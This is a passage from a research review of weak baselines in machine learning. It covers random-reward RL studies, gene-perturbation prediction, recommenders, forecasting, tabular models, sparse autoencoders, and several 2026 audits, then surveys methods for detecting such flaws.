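Correct rewards helped most on every test. On MATH-500, random rewards did hardly better than format rewards, so the model may mainly have learned to format its answers. The starting score is also doubtful, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for this model. Compared with that figure, random rewards produced no gain and correct rewards produced a gain of about 6 points. The SynLogic result is more convincing, since correct rewards raised the score by 41 points while format rewards did not improve it.

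Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help mainly when the model is already good at the task, measured by whether it finds the answer in at least one of several attempts. A competing explanation is contamination. The model may have seen the test problems before, and training on random rewards could help it recall them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the contamination explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards improved the model steadily and random rewards gave unstable results.

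Contamination can't explain all the gains from random rewards. Random rewards also helped on the Operation section of KOR-Bench, where Wu and colleagues found no sign that the model had seen the questions. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly made problems too. They took two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from just before the start of a later training stage and one from just after, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later version's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points.

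Another of their experiments replaced the mathematics questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. Random rewards still raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, the score never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned new mathematics from random text, so training must have made it use abilities it already had.

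GRPO itself may push a model towards behaviour it already favours. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested it on a choice between two equally good actions and found that it drifted towards the one the model already favoured. If the approach a model favours is also its most accurate, this drift would raise its score even though the rewards contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the competing studies used different models, prompts and training settings. It also reports that Qwen's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

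### Training on the test questions

Normally a model that trains on the test questions has a large advantage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked whether this holds for RL. They trained one copy of an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the training questions of the MATH benchmark and another on the test questions. Both copies rose from 68.8% to 74.0% on the test. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, both rose from 52.2% to between 75% and 76%.

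Supervised training did produce a gap on MATH. A copy of the model trained on worked solutions to the training questions scored 42.0%, and one trained on the test answers scored 64.2%. But both scored below the original model, so the supervised training was not done well.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalization from matching familiar patterns. The lack of a gap would also be expected if RL improved a general skill, because the model would then do equally well on both sets of questions. Another likely reason is that, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, which would explain how it could train on the test questions and still get a quarter of them wrong. The experiment makes it unlikely that the gains came from memorising particular test answers during RL, but it can't show what the model learned instead.

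The paper's other tests are less conclusive. After RL on a narrow group of 2,000 problems, the same model gained 7.25 points on the most similar test problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each test group had 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems. In another test, the researchers changed a rule of mathematics, such as the order of operations, and told the model to follow the new rule. The RL-trained model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the changed ones. The paper compares only RL-trained models, so the weakness may have existed before RL.

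### What does RL add?

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with their starting models under equal length limits. Yang divided each change in score into three parts: finishing more answers before the limit, being right more often once finished (reliability), and solving problems that the starting model couldn't (reach). If f is the share of answers a model finishes and r is the share of finished answers that are right, its score is f × r. Leaving reach aside, the change is

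(f₂ − f₁) × r₂ + f₁ × (r₂ − r₁),

where 1 stands for the starting model and 2 for the trained one. Suppose RL raises f from 60% to 80% and r from 70% to 75%. The score rises from 42% to 60%, with 15 of the 18 points due to finishing and 3 to reliability.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes. A longer limit would have given the starting models much of that gain without training. Sixteen of the RL models had trained with limits that their starting models rarely reached. All sixteen became more reliable on physics problems despite training mostly on mathematics.

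Solving problems that had been out of the starting model's reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang counted a problem as out of reach if the starting model finished eight attempts and got every one wrong, and subtracted the problems that only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, about five held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. All 20 starting models could already reason at length, so RL may have had less to add than it would to an ordinary base model.

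Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that RL raised the score of a base model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers then had the base model write solutions, but substituted the RL model's preferred next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain.

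The base model could have achieved that third of the improvement without RL, so giving the baseline a better opening would have reduced the apparent gain. The sampling settings may also matter. On the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, the base model averaged 11.1% with the paper's usual settings but got 15.0% in a single run that always picked the most likely token. The RL model averaged 23.0%, though it might also improve with that setting. A substantial gain remains in either case, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce it.

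### From small models to the frontier

These studies give good reasons to doubt particular papers, especially those that tested a small model once on 30 questions or took its starting score from a poor set-up. They don't show that RL fails. Tu and colleagues, who are among the critics, consider it effective wherever a program can check the answers. In their comparison of two large DeepSeek models on factual questions, the RL-trained R1 left 81 questions unanswered, while its predecessor V3 left 480. On the questions both answered, R1's accuracy was 34.6% and V3's was 27.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, unanswered questions also fell, from 1,136 to 103, but accuracy on the questions both versions answered fell from 12.5% to 10.0%.

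Researchers still disagree about whether longer training adds new abilities. Tu and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that used unusually long RL training and reported solutions its starting model couldn't produce in any number of attempts. In Yang's tests, all of the physics gain from a later version, ProRL v2, came from finishing within its training limit. Those models were small, and leading companies train far larger ones with much more computing power.

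The strongest models of 2026 solve mathematics problems far harder than AIME's, including open research problems. Answer formats and lucky seeds can't explain that. RL is a standard part of training such models, but their developers also change the data, the model's size and the computation it uses at test time. Measuring how much RL contributes would require testing the same model before and after RL under equal conditions, and outsiders rarely have access to the earlier version.

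## How common are weak baselines in other fields?

Critics have retested fluid simulation and deep RL unusually thoroughly. In most other fields, the evidence on weak baselines comes either from retests, in which a group compared well-known methods with a simple alternative, or from audits, which counted one kind of fault across many papers. The retests can't show how common weak baselines are, but they show what happens to a field's claims when someone adds a better baseline, and some are old enough to show what happened afterwards.

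### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Biologists can switch off or turn up a chosen gene in living cells and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes. They can't do this for every gene or pair of genes in every type of cell, so they would like a model to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. Several groups have built foundation models for cell biology, which are large networks trained in advance on measurements from millions of cells. Two of these groups reported that their models, scGPT and scFoundation, could make such predictions.

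Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. One test used cancer cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The baseline used no pairs at all and just added the two single effects:

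prediction for A and B together = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells.

If turning up gene A raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale, and turning up gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 when both are turned up. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

Adding the separate effects of two changes can't predict interactions, where the two together have a surprising effect. Predicting interactions is a large part of why anyone would want a complex model. The data contained 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000, and the deep models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicts an untreated cell. The models mostly predicted that two genes would dampen each other's effects. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were seldom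 right.

In another test, the models had to predict the effects of changing single genes that were never changed in the training data. None consistently beat a baseline that predicted the average response in the training data for every gene.

The original comparisons are part of the explanation. One of the models used for comparison in those papers, CPA, was not designed to handle unseen genes. The linear model in the scGPT paper appears to have predicted no change for any such gene, so it was a nearly trivial baseline.

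Critics can also run a weak version of the methods they criticise. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used default settings, limited fine-tuning to three days, and included three foundation models built for other tasks. They reduced the risk by asking the methods' developers to check the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, which made CPA's results worse. The test covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other groups got similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, beat the leading deep-learning methods with a simple baseline. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

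### Was the scoring rule at fault?

In the main reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) accept the scores but blame the way the critics measured error. They tested on 14 datasets whether each of 13 scoring rules could separate a known good prediction from a known bad one. Squared error and some other rules often did this poorly. Under the rules that passed, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes also the sum of single effects.

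A derivation by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, helps to explain how squared error could mislead. Suppose a cell's response has a part that is common to all gene changes and a part specific to one gene, whose squared size is S. Repeating the experiment would measure both parts, plus noise with total variance V. Now compare three predictions, leaving out the noise in the test measurement itself, which adds the same amount to each:

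| Prediction | Expected squared error | If S = 1 and V = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The common response only | S | 1 |
| The repeated experiment | V | 2 |
| A mixture, with share a of the repeat | (1 − a)² × S + a² × V | 0.67 at best, when a = 1/3 |

A real repeat of the experiment can therefore score worse than the common response, even though it measures the quantity being predicted. A deep model that scores worse in the same way may still have learned something about individual genes. But the mixture beats the average, so the average can be beaten under squared error, which penalises models that predict large departures from it on weak evidence. In the critics' own results, a linear model that had learned from gene changes in another cell line consistently beat everything else, so their measure could also register an improvement.

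The choice of scoring measure can also make models look better than they are. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures. When they correlated predicted with actual gene activity, most methods scored above 0.95 on most datasets. Gene changes with small effects were the easiest to predict, since the treated cells looked much like untreated ones. Scores based on the change in activity showed the opposite pattern. Huang and colleagues found that two common measures did not change when they shuffled the predicted values among the genes, so a model could score well on them while naming the wrong genes. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review that covers both sides, concludes that "the jury is still out" and that the choice of measure should depend on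 what the prediction is for.

### Better data and a model that beats the average

More data have made some real differences between models and simple baselines visible. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) compared over 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They work at GenBio AI, which develops such models. On the gene-pair data, their results largely matched the critics'. On a larger collection, with about 2,000 gene changes in each of four cell lines, some models clearly beat the simple baselines. In one cell line, the best model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average response and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

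That model was a simple one that averaged the responses of the training genes most similar to the new gene. Its gain came from how it described the genes. The ten best descriptions all drew on existing knowledge, such as maps of which proteins interact. Descriptions from scGPT also beat the average response, but those from Geneformer, another foundation model trained on single cells, did worse than the average response. More elaborate prediction methods using the best description did no better than the simple model.

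Simple methods remained competitive elsewhere. More than 300 teams submitted final entries to a public prediction contest, according to the Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Turbine came 15th with a simple model first described in 1970, according to its *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) used a linear model to predict the effects of gene changes in new cell lines. The model did better than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. Huang and colleagues measured how often a method correctly predicted whether each of the 100 most affected genes would rise or fall. On one dataset, their best method beat the average response by 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18). On a second dataset there was no gain, and on a third the result was too uncertain to show whether there was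 one.

In December 2026, Google DeepMind and its collaborators released CellGemma, a language model trained on 564 million cell profiles. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, compared it with eight other methods in 32 settings covering drugs and immune signals as well as genes. On their main measure, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similarly broad scope recovered 31%.

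The developers made these comparisons themselves, but they included the baseline that earlier papers had left out. CellGemma's design also accounts for this baseline, because the model learns only how each response differs from the average. In laboratory tests, compounds it picked made some cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to kill. The critics were right about the models they tested, but concluding that deep learning couldn't do the task would have been a mistake.

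### What became of three older disputes?

Recommender systems choose which films or products to show a customer. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, published in 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to rerun 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Six of the seven often lost to simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers had liked. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

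The same cause was still present in 2023, when Shehzad and Jannach showed that they could make practically any recommender in their comparison come first by tuning it and leaving its rivals untuned. Both studies used stored records of past behaviour, but large companies can also test recommenders on live users. In 2024, Meta's researchers reported that a recommender designed like a language model had improved results in such tests by 12.4%. This is better evidence that large neural recommenders can be worth having, although outsiders can't inspect the baseline system.

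The dispute over forecasting was about transformers, the network design behind language models. Several had set records at predicting quantities such as electricity use and traffic far ahead. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023), Zeng and colleagues beat them on nine datasets with a single layer that takes a weighted sum of past values. They also pointed out that the transformers had predicted the whole period at once, while the older baselines had predicted one step at a time and used each prediction to make the next, so their errors accumulated. The transformers lost their advantage when compared with the single layer, which also predicted the whole period at once.

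Zeng and colleagues had shown that a particular group of transformers was no better than a linear layer, but later transformers didn't share the problem. PatchTST, a transformer from the same year with a different design, reads a time series in short segments and generally did better than the linear layer. Amazon's Chronos, released in 2024, was trained in advance on a large collection of time series, and it forecast new datasets about as well as methods trained specifically on them.

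In the third case, the strongest baseline has changed. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) reported that methods based on decision trees outperformed deep networks on ordinary tables of data, such as customer records. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) cite another team's finding that tree-based methods did better even on the datasets that the deep methods' developers had chosen for their own papers. Ebiele and colleagues point to limited tuning of the trees in those papers, which is hard to excuse because trees train much faster than deep networks.

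In January 2025, TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, outperformed all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, including the tree-based models that had previously led. On classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. A paper about small tables that compares its method only with tuned trees now has a weak baseline, although the same baseline would have been strong in 2022.

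### Tools for looking inside language models

Safety researchers want to detect what a language model represents internally, for example to notice that a user's request is harmful. Several studies in 2025 tested sparse autoencoders against simple alternatives. In one of them, *AxBench*, plain prompting steered a model far better than sparse autoencoders did. For detection, the usual alternative is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

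Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested autoencoders on 113 datasets, using small training sets, rare categories, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. These conditions should favour autoencoders, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features has less room to fit noise. Autoencoders sometimes won on a single dataset. But when the researchers chose a method for each dataset, adding autoencoders to the ordinary methods available did not consistently improve the results. Autoencoders also seemed good at exposing faulty labels and misleading cues, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

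In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompt that it had not been trained on. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder on more conversations closed about half of that gap. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The result is notable because the team had invested heavily in the method and had good reason to want it to work.

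In the 2026 paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues used an even lower baseline, fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values instead of training them. These partly random versions scored close to fully trained ones on common measures of interpretability, concept detection and editing. A good score on those measures is therefore little evidence that training has found the concepts the model really uses, though the result doesn't prove that training found none.

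Defenders of autoencoders answer that most of these tests use them for the wrong job. If researchers already know which concept they want and have labelled examples of it, a probe should do better. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. A related method, HypotheSAEs, uses them to suggest what distinguishes one group of texts from another, such as popular headlines from unpopular ones. Its developers reported that it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings on real data as competing methods.

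The answer is reasonable. A claim about discovery needs a baseline that can also make discoveries, such as a language model that reads the texts and proposes differences, and the HypotheSAEs comparison uses this kind of baseline.

### Three audits from 2026

Graph learning deals with data made of connected items, such as web pages and their links. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper.

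"At least one" makes this figure easy to reach. The collection has about 31 results per paper. If each result had an independent chance p of falling significantly short, the share of papers with at least one shortfall would be

1 − (1 − p)³¹,

which is 67% when p is only 3.5%. The true rate per result is higher on some datasets, up to 29.6% on one called Actor, and many of the shortfalls are large. In 38.5% of cases, using the best published score instead of the printed one would close at least half of the gap between that method and the best result on the dataset.

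Some of the shortfalls may not be faults. Ritzert compares each score with the highest earlier one, which may have come from a lucky run or a slightly different test procedure. Ritzert also counts any difference as significant where neither paper gave a measure of variation, and does not correct for making thousands of comparisons. The shortfalls were less common on a group of datasets with a public list of best scores, which suggests that some researchers don't know that a better score exists.

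The same audit checked whether papers had left out a simple baseline, a network that ignores the connections. In 57.3% of the papers that use a dataset called Cornell, every graph method scores below the best known result for such a network. Ritzert used the best score from any year, so some of those researchers couldn't have known about it. Still, a dataset is a poor test of graph methods if using the connections doesn't help.

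Ebiele and colleagues studied feature selection, in which a program picks the most useful columns of a table before training. They chose 28 papers by hand and recorded each new method's win rate, the share of datasets on which it beat every baseline.

| Period | Baselines per paper | Datasets per paper | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 2.6 | 3.4 | 100% |
| 2010s | 2.9 | 6.9 | 75.7% |
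| 2020s | 7.7 | 11.0 | 68.5% |

Win rates fell as papers added baselines and datasets, which fits the suspicion that using few baselines makes winning easier. But win rates would fall even without bias, because a method has to beat more baselines to come first. The field has also matured, so later methods had stronger baselines to beat. If all methods were equally good, a new one would come first on 28% of datasets against 2.6 baselines and on 11% against 7.7. The published rates are far higher. Either the new methods really are better or researchers chose favourable comparisons, and win rates alone can't show which.

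Only six of the 28 papers compared the new method with using every column, the obvious check on whether selection helps. In Ebiele and colleagues' figures, the new methods in those six papers did better than using every column on about 74% of datasets on average. That doesn't support their conclusion that most new methods beat their rivals but not the use of every column.

The third audit concerns programs that predict which parts of a piece of software contain bugs. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, drew a random sample of 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023, and checked each for nine kinds of problem. They found 427 problems, and only one paper had none. In 43 papers, readers had no way to compare the results with guessing.

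This can happen even when a paper is full of scores. The most popular measure in the sample was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged parts that really have bugs) with recall (the share of buggy parts that the program flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A trivial predictor that flags every part of the software as buggy has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of parts with bugs. Its F1 is 0.33 if 20% of the parts have bugs and 0.67 if half do. An F1 of 0.6 could therefore be far above the trivial predictor's or below it. Destefanis and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 16 of 33 studies contained at least one result worse than chance.

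### Why the percentages don't add up to one rate

| Field | How the auditors chose papers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph learning | Followed citations from known papers | At least one score significantly below an earlier one for the same method | 67.1% of papers |
| Feature selection | Picked 28 papers by hand | Datasets on which the new method beat all baselines | 78% on average |
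| Software defects | Drew 101 papers at random | No way to compare results with guessing | 43 of 101 papers |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because the same paper can pass one audit and fail another. A paper on software defects could report a measure with a clear floor but run its baseline only once, without tuning. The defect audit would not count this as a fault, but the graph audit's method might. A paper on graphs could report the best published score for every competing method but omit the simple network that outperforms them all, and it would not be counted in the 67.1%. The feature-selection figure isn't an error rate, since a new method may actually be better.

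The audits also cover different groups of papers. The 79% in the review of equation solvers applies only to papers that claimed to beat a standard method, which is where a weak baseline is most likely to turn up. Ritzert's collection depends on which papers cite one another and on whether their source files are public. Only the audit on software defects used a random sample, so only its result has a meaningful margin of error. It found that 43 of 101 papers lacked a floor, which implies a true share between about 33% and 52% for papers of that kind in the database the auditors searched. Nobody has made an equally careful estimate of how many papers have a weak baseline.

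## Which methods detect these errors, and how well do they work?

McGreivy and Hakim could find weak baselines in fluid simulation because they knew which numerical methods the papers should have used. Reviewers rarely know a field that well, and few have time to build and run a competing method. Several newer checks need less expertise, though each detects only some of the errors.

### Baselines built by a language model

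In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model build baselines for 36 prediction tasks, such as predicting how well compounds dissolve or how tightly drugs bind to proteins. The tasks came from papers in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals that each presented a deep-learning method. For each task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers, and wrote one program to make the predictions. The program had 30 minutes to run on ordinary processors, with no internet access and no pretrained networks. The researchers repeated this five times per task and used the median result.

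To compare tasks with different scoring rules, they defined simple baseline strength:

strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (deep-learning method − trivial predictor).

A strength of 0 means the automatic baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it matches the published method. In one task, a model predicts a person's finger force from electrodes in the muscles. The trivial predictor's error was 5.59 and the published method's was 1.95. The automatic baseline's error was about 1.91, so its strength is (1.91 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59) = 1.01.

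The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks the automatic baseline matched or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 crashed before producing predictions. Counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

A baseline with a strength of 95% can still have a much larger error than the published method. On a task about the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error was 11.2 and the published method's was 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 95% would have an error of 0.80, more than three times the published method's. A chemist might care about that difference, so the original scores matter as well as the strength.

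The baselines were also "simple" only in a loose sense. The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, not a simple one, and 47 of the 157 scored programs used PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Another 85 used large collections of decision trees. The study therefore shows that a model built quickly with few resources often comes close to the published one, but not that deep learning was unnecessary.

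The task notes gave Claude the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. This probably helped little, because Claude had only one run and no access to the test answers. A more serious worry is that Claude may have been trained on the papers or their data. Ellington and colleagues tested nine tasks, four of them from the main set, withholding progressively more information. The median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and all the data, 0.82 without any text from the paper, 0.17 without the tasks' training data, and 0 without any data. If Claude had been reproducing memorized answers, it should have scored higher than this without the data. It could still have memorized which methods suit such problems.

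The same experiment showed how much the strength can depend on one instruction. The notes for the main experiment included an instruction to fit a separate predictor for each person and direction of movement. Later runs omitted that instruction, and the strength on the finger-force task fell from 1.01 to 0.15 even though the model had the full paper. An automatic baseline may fail only because the model set up the task incorrectly, so a low strength is poor evidence that the published method is good.

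All 36 papers had public data, and papers without it may differ in either direction. The comparison also used published scores instead of rerunning the deep-learning methods. The method doesn't examine the baselines a paper already contains, and a paper on one of the 12 tasks may have reported an equally strong simple baseline, in which case it didn't mislead readers. A high strength is a good reason for a reviewer to ask questions, but the reviewer still has to read the paper. Running the check on papers whose baselines critics have already rebuilt by hand could show how often it is right.

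An easier check for published methods is to compare a baseline's score with a public list of the best score anyone has obtained with each method, such as Ritzert's list for graph learning. This identifies baselines that score well below that best, but not a baseline that nobody has ever run.

### Plotting the score against the tuning budget

A paper can include the right baseline and tune it too little. The plot of expected best score against number of trials, from *Show Your Work*, can reveal this. For a budget of n random trials,

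expected best = sum over the observed scores v of v × [(share of runs scoring at most v)ⁿ − (share scoring below v)ⁿ].

With three runs that scored 70, 72 and 77, and a budget of two trials, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best score is 74.6. The estimate is slightly low because the formula allows the same run to be drawn twice.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews, trying 50 settings of each. Logistic regression did better with up to about 10 trials, and the network did better with more. Reporting only the final scores would have hidden this change.

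The curves can also reveal unequal tuning in older papers. Dodge and colleagues retuned a language-inference model and the three models that its original paper had compared it with. The paper's new model needed about 20 trials to match its published accuracy, while a simple word-matching baseline needed only two. With more trials, every model scored substantially higher than its published result, and which model scored best depended on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues had to guess the original search ranges, so these trial counts are rough.

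A curve drawn from few runs can mislead, because a small uncertainty about single runs grows when a researcher takes the best of many. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 runs from the same records of tuning two text classifiers. One classifier overtook the other in the curves from the first sample but not in those from the second. If the data show only that between 80% and 95% of settings score at most 85 points, the probability that the best of ten settings scores at most 85 is anywhere from 0.80¹⁰ = 11% to 0.95¹⁰ = 60%.

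Lourie and colleagues use this calculation to draw a confidence band around the whole curve. With 48 runs each, the bands for the language model DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor did not overlap at any budget, so the newer model's advantage didn't come from tuning. This is good evidence that the method can settle a real comparison with a manageable number of runs.

Tuning curves can't reveal that a better method was left out, and they depend on the range of settings the researcher chose to search. For popular methods, years of experience have narrowed the sensible ranges, and trial counts don't include this earlier tuning. Few papers have reported even the information that tuning curves require. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the search ranges.

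### Committing to a plan before the results

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis, main measure and planned analysis before they see the data. For a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan before the journal accepts it. Both practices should make selective reporting harder. The clearest measurements of their effect come from medicine and psychology.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register their main outcomes in advance. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports.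 The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Neither comparison was an experiment. Heart treatments may have become harder to improve on after 2000, and psychologists often choose registered reports to repeat findings they already doubt. These explanations probably account for part of the gaps, but they seem unlikely to account for all of the difference between 96% and 44%.

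Workshops at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but no comparable measurement seems to exist for machine learning. Preregistration is also easier to evade there than in medicine, because a researcher can train a small model in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan, which isn't possible with a five-year drug trial. It is more credible when the test data don't exist yet or when a run is too expensive to do twice. For short runs, a time-stamped log of all experiments, which *Show Your Work* cites as another group's recommendation, would help if the software wrote it automatically.

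A plan can also commit researchers to a weak baseline. Registered reports have an advantage here because reviewers can ask for a better baseline before the result is known, when nobody has a reason to resist.

### Hidden answers, checklists and released outputs

In a hidden-answer challenge, the organisers withhold the test answers and score every entry themselves. The best-known scientific example is CASP, held every two years since 1994, in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, nobody could attribute the result to a favourable choice of proteins. Challenges also attract strong baselines because anyone can enter a simple method, as Turbine did in the contest on predicting gene changes.

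Hiding the test answers doesn't limit how many versions a team builds before it submits one, as the dispute over Chatbot Arena showed. *Show Your Work* raises a similar objection to leaderboards, which show test scores but not the tuning behind them. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the top models differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. In one follow-up to the language model BERT, researchers selected the best of 20 or 100 random starts to match BERT's results. A reader of the leaderboard could not have known this if the researchers hadn't disclosed it.

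Checklists ask researchers to report such details. None of the 50 papers in the 2018 sample reported everything on the list that Dodge and colleagues proposed. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examined 10,405 responses to a checklist that language-processing conferences had introduced. Reporting of hyperparameters, validation scores and summary statistics had risen, although researchers said they would release their code for only 46% of submissions. The responses measure the effect on what papers disclose, but not whether baselines became stronger, because a researcher can truthfully report a tuning budget of one.

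Releasing every model output lets outsiders rescore the answers. In Lyu's study of answer formats, rescoring the same outputs removed almost all of one apparent gain. Released outputs also let readers calculate uncertainty and use averages such as the interquartile mean. They don't help if researchers release only the outputs of their best run.

### Leaving out part of the input

None of these methods is designed to catch shortcuts. The simplest check for shortcuts is a partial-input test, which removes information the model needs to do the task as intended. If the score stays well above the trivial predictor's, the model can get many answers right in some other way.

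In an early use of the test, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each language inference pair, as reported in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. It was right on about 53% of MNLI and 67% of SNLI, an older benchmark, while guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as negative words in contradictions.

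The test can't detect a cue that depends on the part removed. A model needs both sentences as input to use the words they share, so the test would have missed the overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues later found in MNLI.

Tests of image and video understanding have the same weakness on a larger scale. *MMGist* (2026) reports that language models given only the text were right on 66.7% of AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% of MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks without the videos:

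| Model, without the video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

VideoMME's designers removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer from the text alone, but this kind of filter becomes less effective as newer models know more and get better at eliminating wrong options. For example, one question asks in which direction a person is pouring cooking oil, and the options include "onto the floor" and "into the wok".

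Zhang and colleagues also used the test to filter training data. They removed every question that a small model could answer without the image or video, which left 69.1% of the data. Training a video model on the remainder improved it by up to 6.2 points more than training it on the full set. This suggests that the test identifies questions that do little to train a model to use visual information.

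### How much does a blind score overstate the problem?

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that they kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This figure counts lucky guesses as evidence of a shortcut. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts chance first:

retained share = (score without image − chance) / (score with image − chance).

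Before the correction, a small model kept 83% of its accuracy on one benchmark and 85% on another without the image, so it seemed to need the image about equally on both. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%.

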